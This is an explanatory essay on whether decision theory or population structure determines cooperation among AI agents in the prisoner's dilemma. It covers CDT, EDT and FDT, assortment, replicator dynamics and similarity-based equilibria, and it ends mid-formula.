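# Decision Theory or Population Structure: What Determines Whether AI Agents Cooperate?

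## What are the two hypotheses, and what would each predict?

AI agents increasingly deal with each other when they bid in auctions, trade, share roads, or act for users whose interests differ. In some of these situations, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but every agent would be better off if none did. Game theorists, philosophers, biologists and machine-learning researchers have studied when agents cooperate in these situations, and much of their work supports one of two hypotheses. According to the decision hypothesis, cooperation depends on how each agent decides, above all on whether it treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. According to the population hypothesis, cooperation depends on which agents are in the population, which of them meet, and how similar those that meet are.

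### The standard game

Both hypotheses have the same usual test case, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Call the version with these payoffs the standard game:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 for each | 0 for the agent, 3 for the partner |
| **Agent defects** | 3 for the agent, 0 for the partner | 1 for each |

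*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents built on large language models, uses these same numbers. It describes them as a cooperator giving up 1 so that its partner gains 2.

If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns 1 more either way, so the agent doesn't need to predict what the partner will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Two players who both follow this argument earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each by both cooperating.

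In early 1950, two researchers, Flood and Dresher, persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences that gave the game its name, to make the idea accessible to psychologists.

### Three ways of deciding

A decision procedure is the rule by which an agent turns its beliefs and goals into a choice. A decision theory is a general account of which procedure is rational. Three theories matter here, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write all three as versions of one formula. The agent picks the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

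EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(*o*) is how much the agent values outcome *o*, and P(*a* ↪ *o*) is the probability of that outcome in the hypothetical case where the agent does *a*. The theories disagree only about how to construct that hypothetical case.

That disagreement is easiest to see when an agent plays the standard game against an exact copy of itself. The two sit in separate rooms with the same information, and they reason in the same way. Neither can affect the other, and both know all of this.

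**Causal decision theory (CDT)** tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence, including the copy's choice. Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Defecting is worth 1 more for every value of *p*, which is the dominance argument in algebra. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts the principle as preferring an efficacious act, which helps cause a good outcome, to a merely auspicious one, which is only evidence of it.

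Under **evidential decision theory (EDT)**, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected payoff, using probabilities conditional on the act. An agent that learns it has cooperated also learns that its copy has cooperated, so cooperating is worth 2. Defecting is worth 1 by the same reasoning, so an EDT agent cooperates. It compares only the two outcomes in which the players match. The dominance argument also includes the two mismatched outcomes, which will not happen between exact copies.

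Under **functional decision theory (FDT)**, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The agent and its copy run the same procedure, so if it outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and get 2, and if it outputs "defect", both defect and get 1. An FDT agent therefore also cooperates, though its reasoning is closer to CDT. Both FDT and CDT agents consider what would follow from a change, but an FDT agent imagines changing the output of a computation, while a CDT agent imagines changing one physical act.

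EDT and FDT agree about copies but disagree about correlations that don't come from a shared decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A simple EDT agent refrains because smoking would be bad news about its health. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion neither runs nor predicts its decision procedure. Agents using some refined versions of EDT also smoke, so the case is less decisive against EDT than it looks. FDT also has a problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares concede. If a procedure outputs "cooperate", it does so by logical necessity, so to consider what would happen if it output "defect", the agent has to imagine something logically impossible. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to do that.

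The distinction could matter for two AI systems. They may behave alike because they run the same procedure, or only because a shared history gave them the same habit. EDT counts either kind of similarity as long as it makes one system's choice evidence about the other's.

### Population structure

Population structure is the make-up of a population and the pattern of who interacts with whom. It has three parts.

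A population's composition is the types of agent in it and how many there are of each. A marketplace with nine copies of one model and one copy of another has a different composition from a marketplace split evenly between the two.

Matching is who meets whom. The baseline is a well-mixed population, in which any two individuals are equally likely to interact. In *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) treat this as an idealisation, since neighbours meet more often than distant individuals and friends more often than strangers. Their alternatives include networks, where agents interact only with agents they are linked to, and groups, where they interact only with fellow members.

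Similarity between agents that meet is harder to define, because agents can be alike in several respects. They may share a model, training data, or just a tendency to act the same way. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that an exact copy of a language-model agent would need not only the same base model but also the same numerical compression, surrounding software and instructions. Two users who give the same model different prompts therefore create somewhat different agents.

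For likeness in behaviour there is a standard measure, assortment. It is how much likelier a cooperator is than a defector to meet a cooperator:

*r* = P(C given C) − P(C given D)

Here P(C given C) is the chance that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, and P(C given D) is the chance that a defector's partner is a cooperator. In a large well-mixed population the two chances are equal, so *r* is 0. If cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors only defectors, *r* is 1. The measure comes from the economist Theodore Bergstrom, who called it the index of assortativity. His *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* connects it to Hamilton's theory of kin selection, the biological account of why animals help their relatives.

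Assortment, *r*, is the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the chance that a defector does, so it can be high even where cooperators are rare. If half the population cooperates and the two chances are 70% and 30%, *r* is 0.4. If only one in ten cooperates and the chances are 46% and 6%, *r* is still 0.4, although a cooperator meets a defector more often than not. The two chances can't vary freely, because each mixed meeting involves one cooperator and one defector. If *x* is the share of cooperators, then *x*(1 − P(C given C)) must equal (1 − *x*)P(C given D), which follows from the accounting in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation* (Sobkowicz, 2003). In the second population, both sides equal 0.054.

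The measure *r* is also undefined when a population consists entirely of one agent's copies and all of them cooperate, because there are no defectors to compare them with. Assortment therefore can't be used to measure likeness in this population, even though likeness is at its maximum.

### How a population changes

So far the population stands still. Replicator dynamics, the most common model of change, make types that earn more than the population average more common, and types that earn less rarer. If *x* is the share of cooperators, *f*<sub>C</sub> their average payoff and *f̄* the average payoff of everyone, then the rate of change is

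d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f*<sub>C</sub> − *f̄*)

In a well-mixed population playing the standard game, a cooperator earns 2*x* on average and a defector earns 1 + 2*x*. (These are the CDT agent's two sums, with the share *x* in place of the probability *p*.) The average over everyone is 1 + *x*. Cooperators earn 1 − *x* less than that, so their share changes at the rate −*x*(1 − *x*). This rate is negative whenever the population contains both types, so cooperation dies out.

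Cooperation can disappear quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a model in which each type's share of the population is multiplied every generation by its payoff and divided by the average payoff. If reproduction depends only on payoffs from the standard game, a population that starts with 90% cooperators has 85% after one generation, 56% after four, 9% after seven and less than 0.1% after nine.

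The model doesn't require biology. The encyclopedia's entry allows for cultural evolution, in which beliefs and norms spread, and the model could also apply to a market where users drop the AI agents that earn them less. The agents don't need to think, either. Bergstrom's are "hardwired" to cooperate or defect, which makes his model about as pure a statement of the population hypothesis as possible.

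### Strong and weak forms

The strong form of the decision hypothesis is that agents' decision procedures alone determine whether they cooperate. It predicts that if the procedures stay the same and only the pairings change, the rate of cooperation will not change. A population of agents that cooperate under one set of pairings and defect under another, with the same procedures, would refute it.

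EDT agents are one such population. An EDT agent cooperates with its copy but defects against a partner whose choice it regards as unrelated to its own, because its own choice is then no evidence about the partner's. Between these extremes, how strongly the two choices must be linked for the agent to cooperate depends on the payoffs. So the people most inclined to think that decision theory matters have good reason to reject the strong form of the decision hypothesis.

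The strong population hypothesis is that composition, matching and likeness alone determine the outcome. Replacing every CDT agent with an EDT agent changes who is in the population. If that counted as a change of composition, any effect of decision procedure would also count as an effect of population, and no test could refute the hypothesis. A sensible convention is to treat a change in how a type makes its choices as a change of decision procedure, and a change in the numbers or pairings of types as a change of structure. The hypothesis then predicts that agents in the same numbers, with the same pairings and the same degree of likeness, will cooperate equally often whichever procedure they use. Pairs of exact copies are a counterexample, at least in theory, because CDT copies defect and earn 1 each while EDT copies cooperate and earn 2 each, even though the structure is identical.

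Both strong forms therefore fail for ideal agents. Either could still be nearly true of the systems people build, since a trained model need not follow any of the three theories. If changing how these models reason never changed what they do, the strong population hypothesis would be true of them.

According to the weak decision hypothesis, changing agents' decision procedures affects cooperation more than changing the population structure does. According to the weak population hypothesis, population structure has the larger effect. To test them, an experimenter would vary both factors and compare the changes in cooperation. If re-pairing the same agents changed cooperation much more than changing how they decide, that would count against the weak decision hypothesis. The opposite result would count against the weak population hypothesis.

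The ideal agents show how slippery this comparison is. Here is what each does in a single round of the standard game:

| | Partner is an exact copy | Partner's choice is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT agents** | defect | defect |
| **EDT agents** | cooperate | defect |

Switching from CDT to EDT raises cooperation by 100 percentage points among copies and has no effect among unrelated partners, so its average effect is 50 points. Switching from unrelated partners to copies raises cooperation by 100 points among EDT agents and has no effect among CDT agents, so its average effect is also 50 points. But an experimenter who studied only copies would conclude that the decision procedure explains everything, and one who studied only EDT agents would conclude that the population does.

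### What "matters more" can mean

Part of the dispute is over the word "matters", which people use in at least three senses.

One is necessity, meaning that there is no cooperation without the factor. A single counterexample refutes such a claim. Evidential reasoning is not necessary for cooperation in general, because with enough assortment Bergstrom's hardwired cooperators can do as well as defectors without reasoning. In the table above, however, both evidential reasoning and a similar partner are necessary. A necessary factor may still explain little of the observed variation in cooperation. If practically every agent in a market already has it, differences in cooperation there must come from other factors.

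Another sense is a larger average effect, which is what the weak hypotheses compare. This average depends on which cases are included. Adding ten more kinds of unrelated partner to the table would shrink the average effect of switching to EDT towards zero without changing any agent's behaviour. There is also no common unit for comparing the size of a step from CDT to EDT with that of a step from random matching to an *r* of 0.4, so a claim about average effects is only as good as the reasons for choosing those steps.

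In the practical sense, the factor that matters is the one a designer can more easily change, which depends on the designer. A company that trains a model can try to influence how it reasons about similar agents, but may not control which agents it meets after release. Someone who runs a marketplace can decide which agents are paired but can't change how they reason. For the marketplace operator, a modest effect of matching may be more useful than a large effect of decision theory.

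### Why AI agents make the question concrete

Playing a game against an exact copy of oneself is a thought experiment for humans but close to routine for software. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that copying is normal for programs, and that different people may well use copies or near-copies of the same agent. Kundu and colleagues add that agents that meet will often run on the same model, because users want one of the few most capable ones. Even models from different companies behave alike in many respects, partly because their training data overlap.

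Researchers can therefore vary the similarity between agents and report it to them. Kundu and colleagues did this with nine language models. Eight defected essentially every time in the plain one-shot game, but six of the nine cooperated fully when told they were 100% similar to the other player.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, neither gains by switching to a different program, since the other side would then defect. The arrangement is fragile because even a harmless difference in the code ends cooperation, and later proposals try to fix this. It is also hard to assign to either hypothesis, because the program is a decision procedure but it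 responds to its partner's similarity to itself.

Finally, developers can control which partners an agent learns from far more than anyone can for a human. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Agents that played half their games against other learners and half against a varied pool of simple fixed strategies learned to cooperate, while agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection.

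Weis and colleagues also ran a version that kept the mixed pool but told each agent at the start whom it was facing. Those agents ended in mutual defection too. The same mix of partners led to opposite outcomes depending on whether the agents had to work out who their partner was. Composition seems to matter, but this result is evidence against the view that the mix alone determines whether agents cooperate.

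### The third possibility: rules

Cooperation might depend on the rules of the game rather than on decision theory or population structure. Repeating the game changes its rules, and Conitzer and Oesterheld call repetition perhaps the best-known way to achieve cooperation. Suppose two players meet again and again, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Permanent cooperation in the standard game is then worth 2/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, worth 3 + γ/(1 − γ) in total. Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 1/2 or more. CDT agents can make this calculation too, and they needn't resemble each other to cooperate.

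Contracts can produce cooperation even in a single round. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay that cooperator 1.5. The lone defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1.5, and the lone cooperator's rises from 0 to 1.5. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does (2 against 1.5 if the partner cooperates, 1.5 against 1 if it defects), so the same dominance argument now leads to cooperation. But the players need a way to agree on the contract and someone to enforce it.

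If rules matter more than either decision procedures or population structure, the same agents with the same partners should cooperate at very different rates as the rules change. Tewolde and colleagues report roughly that pattern for language models. The models defected throughout the unmodified games and cooperated most under contracts and when they could delegate their choice to a third party, called a mediator.

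Rules and matching need to be distinguished carefully, because repetition affects both. Keeping two agents together for many rounds determines who meets whom, but it also lets each agent punish the other. A workable distinction is that matching covers which agents meet, and rules cover what they can see, do and lose once they have met. Under this distinction, an experimenter who compares fixed pairs with constantly changing partners, and lets the agents remember earlier rounds, has changed the rules as well as the population. More cooperation among the fixed pairs would then be weak evidence for the population hypothesis, since the threat of retaliation could explain the entire increase.

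## When does the way an agent decides make it cooperate?

An EDT agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against a partner whose choice it regards as unrelated to its own. Most partners fall between these cases, so in practice much depends on how strong the link between their choices must be for the agent to cooperate.

### The match-probability threshold

In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* is the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* is the payoff from mutual defection, and *S* is the payoff from cooperating with a defector, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. The match probability, *q*, is the probability the agent assigns to its partner making the same choice. To keep the algebra short, we assume *q* is the same whichever choice the agent makes.

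If the agent cooperates, its partner cooperates with probability *q* and defects with probability 1 − *q*, so cooperating is worth *qR* + (1 − *q*)*S*. By the same reasoning, defecting is worth *qP* + (1 − *q*)*T*. An EDT agent therefore cooperates when

*qR* + (1 − *q*)*S* > *qP* + (1 − *q*)*T*

which rearranges to

*q*(*R* − *P*) > (1 − *q*)(*T* − *S*)

The left side is what the agent gains by cooperating if the choices match, weighted by the chance of a match. The right side is what it loses if they don't match, weighted in the same way. Solving for *q* gives

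*q* > (*T* − *S*) / ((*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*))

In the standard game, *T* − *S* is 3 and *R* − *P* is 1, so the threshold is 0.75. An agent that thinks there is an 80% chance of a match expects 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. At 70%, it expects 1.4 from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting.

The threshold is above 1/2 in every prisoner's dilemma, because *T* − *S* is always larger than *R* − *P*, but it can be only slightly above. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game between psychological twins in which mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each and mutual defection pays $1,000 each. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and its partner gets nothing. The threshold in this game is 0.5005, so an EDT agent would cooperate even with a partner it expected to match its choice only 51% of the time.

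A CDT agent doesn't use *q*. By the dominance argument, it defects no matter how likely it thinks its partner is to cooperate. Evidence of similarity may change that estimate and the payoff the agent expects, but it can't change the agent's choice. For example, an agent that is 90% sure its copy will cooperate expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.8 from defecting.

An FDT agent cooperates with a copy, as an EDT agent does, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, they give the same answer to the same sum, even though neither affects the other. An FDT agent likewise treats its choice and its copy's choice as results of the same calculation, and picks the result that is best when both players act on it. Occasional errors in one calculator weaken the link without removing it, so an FDT agent can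 also cooperate with an imperfect copy.

EDT and FDT disagree when the agents' choices are correlated for some reason other than a shared procedure, as in the smoking lesion case. Suppose two agents run unrelated procedures, but the same training data gave them the same leaning, and their choices match 90% of the time. A simple EDT agent cooperates, since 0.9 is above the 0.75 threshold. An FDT agent defects, because a different output from its own procedure would not change its partner's leaning.

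### Correlation and control

Causal theorists object that an EDT agent confuses evidence about its partner with influence over its partner. The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

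In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes only the opaque box, since it expects $990,000 from doing so and $11,000 from taking both boxes. A CDT agent takes both, since its choice can't change what is in the opaque box. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. The partner's cooperation corresponds to the million dollars, and defecting to taking the extra thousand.

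The objection is most persuasive if we imagine a friend who can see the partner's choice and wants the agent to earn as much as possible. The friend will recommend defecting whether the partner has cooperated or defected. The agent knows this, so it seems perverse to cooperate.

The usual reply is that two EDT copies cooperate and so earn twice as much in the standard game as two CDT copies. If the aim of a decision theory is to get good outcomes, this result counts against CDT.

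Causal theorists answer that some situations reward irrationality, a defence that Yudkowsky and Soares trace to the philosopher James Joyce. On this view, the comparison is unfair because the two agents had different opportunities. The EDT agent had a cooperating partner and could have earned 3 by defecting, while the CDT agent had a defecting partner and would have earned 0 by cooperating. Given its partner's choice, each agent did better by defecting than by cooperating.

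Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, regardless of how the agent reaches its decision. They accept that other problems can be rigged. For example, a predictor might pay only agents that follow the rule of always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet, but success on that problem would be no argument for the rule.

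They also point out that a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the prediction. It would refuse to bind itself not to smoke in the smoking lesion case, since that wouldn't improve its health, so the two problems differ even by causal standards. By the same logic, a CDT agent about to be copied would want to commit itself to cooperate, because the commitment would cause the copy to cooperate too.

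A causal theorist can accept all of this and still say that defecting is rational for an agent that has made no commitment. The two sides still disagree about whether to judge an act by its own effects or by the procedure that produces it. Better data on payoffs wouldn't settle that, because both sides already agree on what each kind of agent does and earns.

Some evidential theorists have refined EDT so that an agent smokes in the smoking lesion case. One argument is that an agent that already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about its health from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares note that these refinements can also lead an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the twin dilemma has the same structure, a refined EDT agent may defect against its copy. The claim that EDT agents cooperate with copies is therefore safest for the simple version of the theory.

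The dispute matters less for building AI agents than it might seem. A developer who accepts CDT and expects many copies of an agent to meet has a causal reason to make the agent cooperate with its copies, because the developer's choice affects every copy.

### Programs that read each other

CDT agents can cooperate in a single round if they choose programs instead of acts, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's source-code game. A player facing a program that cooperates only with identical code earns 2 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else.

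This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own choice, and game theorists call it a program equilibrium. Both players can reason causally throughout. Changing one's program changes what the other program reads, which causes that program to act differently, so the dominance argument no longer applies.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) lists three obstacles to relying on agents reading each other's programs to cooperate. Agents can rarely inspect each other completely. A game with fully visible programs usually has many equilibria, some worse for the players than those of the original game. And for neural networks, at least one model would have to take as input a model at least as large as itself, whereas most successful models are far larger than their inputs.

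### Policies that see a similarity score

Their alternative is to show each agent a single number that measures how different the two agents' policies are. Each player submits a policy, the policies receive the number, and then they act. In the simplest example a policy is just a threshold θ, and it cooperates if the measured difference is at most θ. The measured difference is

|θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>2</sub>| + *Z*

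where *Z* is random noise between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and a separate draw for each player. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the true difference is 1/4. The first player then cooperates only if its noise is at most 1/4, which happens a quarter of the time. The second cooperates if its noise is at most 1/2, which happens half the time.

Now suppose both players submit a threshold of 1. The true difference is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. Would either gain by lowering its threshold to 1 − *d*? The true difference becomes *d*, which has two effects:

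- The player that lowered its threshold now cooperates only if *d* + *Z* ≤ 1 − *d*, so it defects with probability 2*d* (as long as *d* is at most 1/2).
- Its partner cooperates only if *d* + *Z* ≤ 1, so the partner defects with probability *d*.

In the standard game, a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 when its partner defects. Lowering its threshold by *d* therefore gains 2*d* and loses 2*d*, so the player has no reason to do it. Once *d* passes 1/2, the player is already defecting every time, and lowering the threshold further only makes its partner defect more. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help either, because the player already cooperates every time and the resulting difference between their thresholds makes its partner defect sometimes.

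Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in the standard game, but a weak one, since a player loses nothing by a small deviation. Oesterheld and colleagues use a version in which a partner's cooperation is worth 3 instead of 2. The same deviation then gains 2*d* and loses 3*d*, so both players do better by keeping their thresholds at 1.

A similarity score makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both players always defect, which is also an equilibrium. Any threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium too if both players use it. If both use 1/2, for example, each cooperates half the time.

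More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, the players can reach in equilibrium any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee for itself, which is 1 in the standard game. Full access to source code allows exactly the same outcomes. Some of these outcomes are unequal. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other defects a third of the time, so that they earn about 1.33 and 2.33. But if the measure meets a few natural conditions, such as never rating another policy as closer than an exact copy, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff.

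Learning to cooperate in this way is hard, even when a cooperative equilibrium exists. When Oesterheld and colleagues randomly initialized two neural networks and let each learn the best response to the other, the networks usually both defected. Networks reached partial cooperation when the researchers first pretrained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies.

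The players must also be unable to change their minds after they see the score. A CDT agent that saw a high similarity score and then chose again would defect, because its choice could no longer change the score. So in both this game and the source-code game, CDT agents cooperate because they can commit to a policy and their partners can observe something about it.

### Similarity as a belief

Kundu and colleagues also build a theory around a similarity number, but theirs works without any commitment. Their number, *s*, is the probability that a partner would make the same change as the agent rather than keep its current choice. Suppose all players use the same strategy and one considers switching. The strategy is stable if no switch looks profitable to that player. In a Nash equilibrium, the player assumes that nobody else will switch, while in what Kundu and colleagues call a similarity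 equilibrium, it assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability *s*.

At *s* = 0, the other players never change strategy when one player does, so the definition reduces to an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. At *s* = 1, they always make the same change, so a player compares only outcomes in which everyone does the same thing and picks the best one. An EDT agent chooses this way when it faces exact copies of itself.

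Deriving the threshold for the standard game takes two steps. Start from mutual cooperation, which pays 2. A player that switches to defecting gets 1 if its partner switches too and 3 if its partner stays, so it expects

*s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 3 = 3 − 2*s*

Cooperation is stable when this is no more than 2, so *s* must be at least 1/2. Then start from mutual defection, which pays 1. A player that switches to cooperating gets 2 if its partner follows and 0 if not, so it expects 2*s*. Defection is stable when *s* is at most 1/2. Above 1/2 only cooperation survives, and below 1/2 only defection does. (The earlier threshold was 0.75 because *q* also counts matches that would have happened by chance.)

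Raising the value of a partner's cooperation lowers the threshold. When Kundu and colleagues raise the payoffs to 5 for mutual cooperation and 6 for a lone defector, the threshold falls to 1/5. With payoffs of 10 and 11, it falls to 1/10.

These games have a single threshold because defecting gains the same amount whatever the partner does. With another common set of payoffs, *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, full defection is stable under the same definition only up to *s* = 1/4, and full cooperation only from *s* = 2/3. Between those values the agents randomise, and at *s* = 1/2 they cooperate two-thirds of the time. Kundu and colleagues also construct a three-action game, similar to rock-paper-scissors, that has no similarity equilibrium for any *s* strictly between 0 and 1.

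Both theories use a measure of similarity, but they give different reasons to cooperate. In the game that Oesterheld and colleagues study, a player that submits a less cooperative policy causes its partner to see a larger difference. In a similarity equilibrium, the agent's switch doesn't affect its partner and is only evidence of what the partner will do. Kundu and colleagues accept that a CDT agent that regards similarity as mere correlation will defect at every value of *s*. They offer the theory mainly as a description of how language models behave, and leave open whether ideal agents should reason this way.

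### Agents that predict their own actions

Kundu and colleagues take *s* as given. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent could arrive at a belief of this kind. A conventional Bayesian agent revises its beliefs about its environment as observations come in, and treats its own policy as separate. An embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which specifies the agent's own behaviour along with everyone else's. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and learns from both.

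At each step, the agent predicts what it would observe given each action it could take. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, then uses what it observes to update its beliefs about which universe it is in. If a copy of the agent exists in some of the universes it considers likely, its own cooperation is evidence that it is in one where both cooperate.

These agents use EDT by design. Meulemans and colleagues prefer it to CDT because it makes new ways of cooperating possible, and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent the interventions that CDT requires. Since the first reason is already about cooperation, the fact that these agents cooperate isn't independent support for choosing EDT.

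In the main example, two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither has any reason to fear retaliation. The agents are exact copies but don't know it. Each initially assigns probability α to its partner being a copy, and the remaining probability to its partner's policy being an independent draw from a large pool of possible policies.

In the standard game, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the partner is a copy (2 instead of 1) and 1 less if the partner is independent. The agent therefore cooperates if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be a copy. This is the same threshold of 1/2 as before, with the probability of facing a copy replacing *s*.

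If α is below 1/2, both agents begin by defecting. But copies always make the same move, while independent agents do so only some of the time, so every matching round is evidence that the partner is a copy. Let *m<sub>k</sub>* be the initial probability that a policy from the pool would defect in all of the first *k* rounds, if its partner did too. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the partner is a copy is

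α / (α + (1 − α)*m<sub>k</sub>*)

Suppose the initial probability of facing a copy, α, is 10%, and each early round eliminates half of the other remaining policies, weighted by probability. The probability of facing a copy then rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and, after four rounds, 64%. Both agents defect in the first four rounds and cooperate from the fifth on.

The same two copies might never cooperate if they started with a different belief. If agents that would defect forever against a defector make up a fifth of the pool by probability, the copies can cooperate only when α is above 1/6. Below that, each can always explain its partner's defections by assuming the partner is an unrelated agent that never cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be high because a universe with two identical agents is simpler, taking roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents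 of similar complexity. This gives an ideal reasoner a reason to expect copies, but it doesn't show that any trained model expects them. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, reporting stable cooperation among planning agents built on foundation models.

In the 2025 paper, a conventional Bayesian agent also learns to cooperate in the same repeated game, under the same condition on α, because one of the environments it considers possible copies whatever it does. This hypothesis is false, since the partner is a separate agent that moves at the same time, but two copies of the agent playing each other never observe anything that contradicts it. An observer who saw only the moves couldn't tell this agent from one that reasons evidentially.

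The second result concerns more general settings, in which agents are also unsure about their rewards and can't see everything that others do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in these settings any set of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium from the agents' own point of view, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its current policy would be disastrous, and so never try one and never learn whether it was right. The theory is therefore consistent with cooperation in these settings, but also with almost any other behavior.

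### Decision procedure or observation?

One way to sort these results is to ask whether cooperation would survive if CDT agents took over, and what the agents need to know about each other:

| Result | Would CDT agents cooperate? | What agents need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Match probability above the threshold | No | Enough to believe that their choices are linked |
| Program equilibrium | Yes | The partner's source code |
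| Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium | Yes | A score that depends on both policies |
| Similarity equilibrium | No, if they see similarity as mere correlation | The similarity *s* |
| Embedded Bayesian agents | Only through a false causal belief | What the partner has done so far |

Program equilibrium and the similarity score both depend on agents observing something about each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the score is constant, and so carries no information, the only equilibria are those of the original game, in which both players defect. Both mechanisms change the rules rather than the matching, because they alter what agents can see and do once they have met. They support neither the decision hypothesis nor the population hypothesis.

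The other three results depend on the decision procedure, but they also depend on what the agents know. Showing CDT agents each other's policies can make them cooperate, but more information can also make cooperation less likely. An EDT agent cooperates with its copy because its own choice is evidence about a choice it can't see. If it sees that the copy has already cooperated, its own choice is no longer evidence about the copy's, so it defects to earn 3 instead of 2.

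Embedded agents' initial beliefs about whom they are likely to meet also affect whether they cooperate, even when their decision procedure is the same. In the repeated game, two identical EDT agents eventually cooperate if their α is high but never do if it is low.

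## How can population structure sustain cooperation without any reasoning?

Hardwired agents like Bergstrom's either cooperate with everyone they meet or defect against everyone. In a well-mixed population playing the standard game, the cooperators die out. If they survive when agents meet in some other pattern, that pattern must be the reason.

### The assortment rule

In the standard game, everyone in effect starts with 1, and a cooperator gives up 1 (the cost, *c*) to give its partner 2 (the benefit, *b*). We can ignore the starting 1 because cooperators and defectors both get it.

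A cooperator always pays *c*, and receives *b* whenever its partner cooperates, so on average it earns *b*P(C given C) − *c*. A defector earns *b*P(C given D). The difference between them is *rb* − *c*, where *r* is assortment, and the replicator equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*rb* − *c*)

Cooperators therefore spread when *rb* > *c*. In the standard game, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so *r* must exceed 1/2. (The threshold for similarity, *s*, was also 1/2, because average fitness and evidential expected utility have the same form.)

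In 1979, Alan Grafen introduced the simplest model that produces a given *r*. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (Cooney, Allen and Veller, 2015) also uses it. With probability *r*, an agent meets one of its own type, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. Suppose *r* is 0.6 and only a tenth of the population cooperates. Cooperators then meet cooperators 64% of the time and earn 1.28, while defectors meet cooperators 4% of the time and earn 1.08. If nine-tenths cooperate, the payoffs are 1.92 and 1.72. Cooperators earn 0.2 more in both cases, so they can spread from a small minority.

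Other prisoner's dilemmas can have two thresholds. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, cooperators die out if *r* is below 1/3 and take over if it is above 1/2. Between those values, cooperators and defectors coexist. At *r* = 0.4, for example, the population settles at one-third cooperators.

Luck also matters in a finite population. Cooney and colleagues study one in which, at each step, one agent reproduces, with better-paid agents likelier to do so, and a random agent dies. They compare the chance that a single cooperator's descendants eventually replace a population of defectors with the chance that a single defector's descendants replace a population of cooperators. In the standard game, their formula for the ratio of these chances reduces to

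exp(*w*(*N* − 1)(2*r* − 1))

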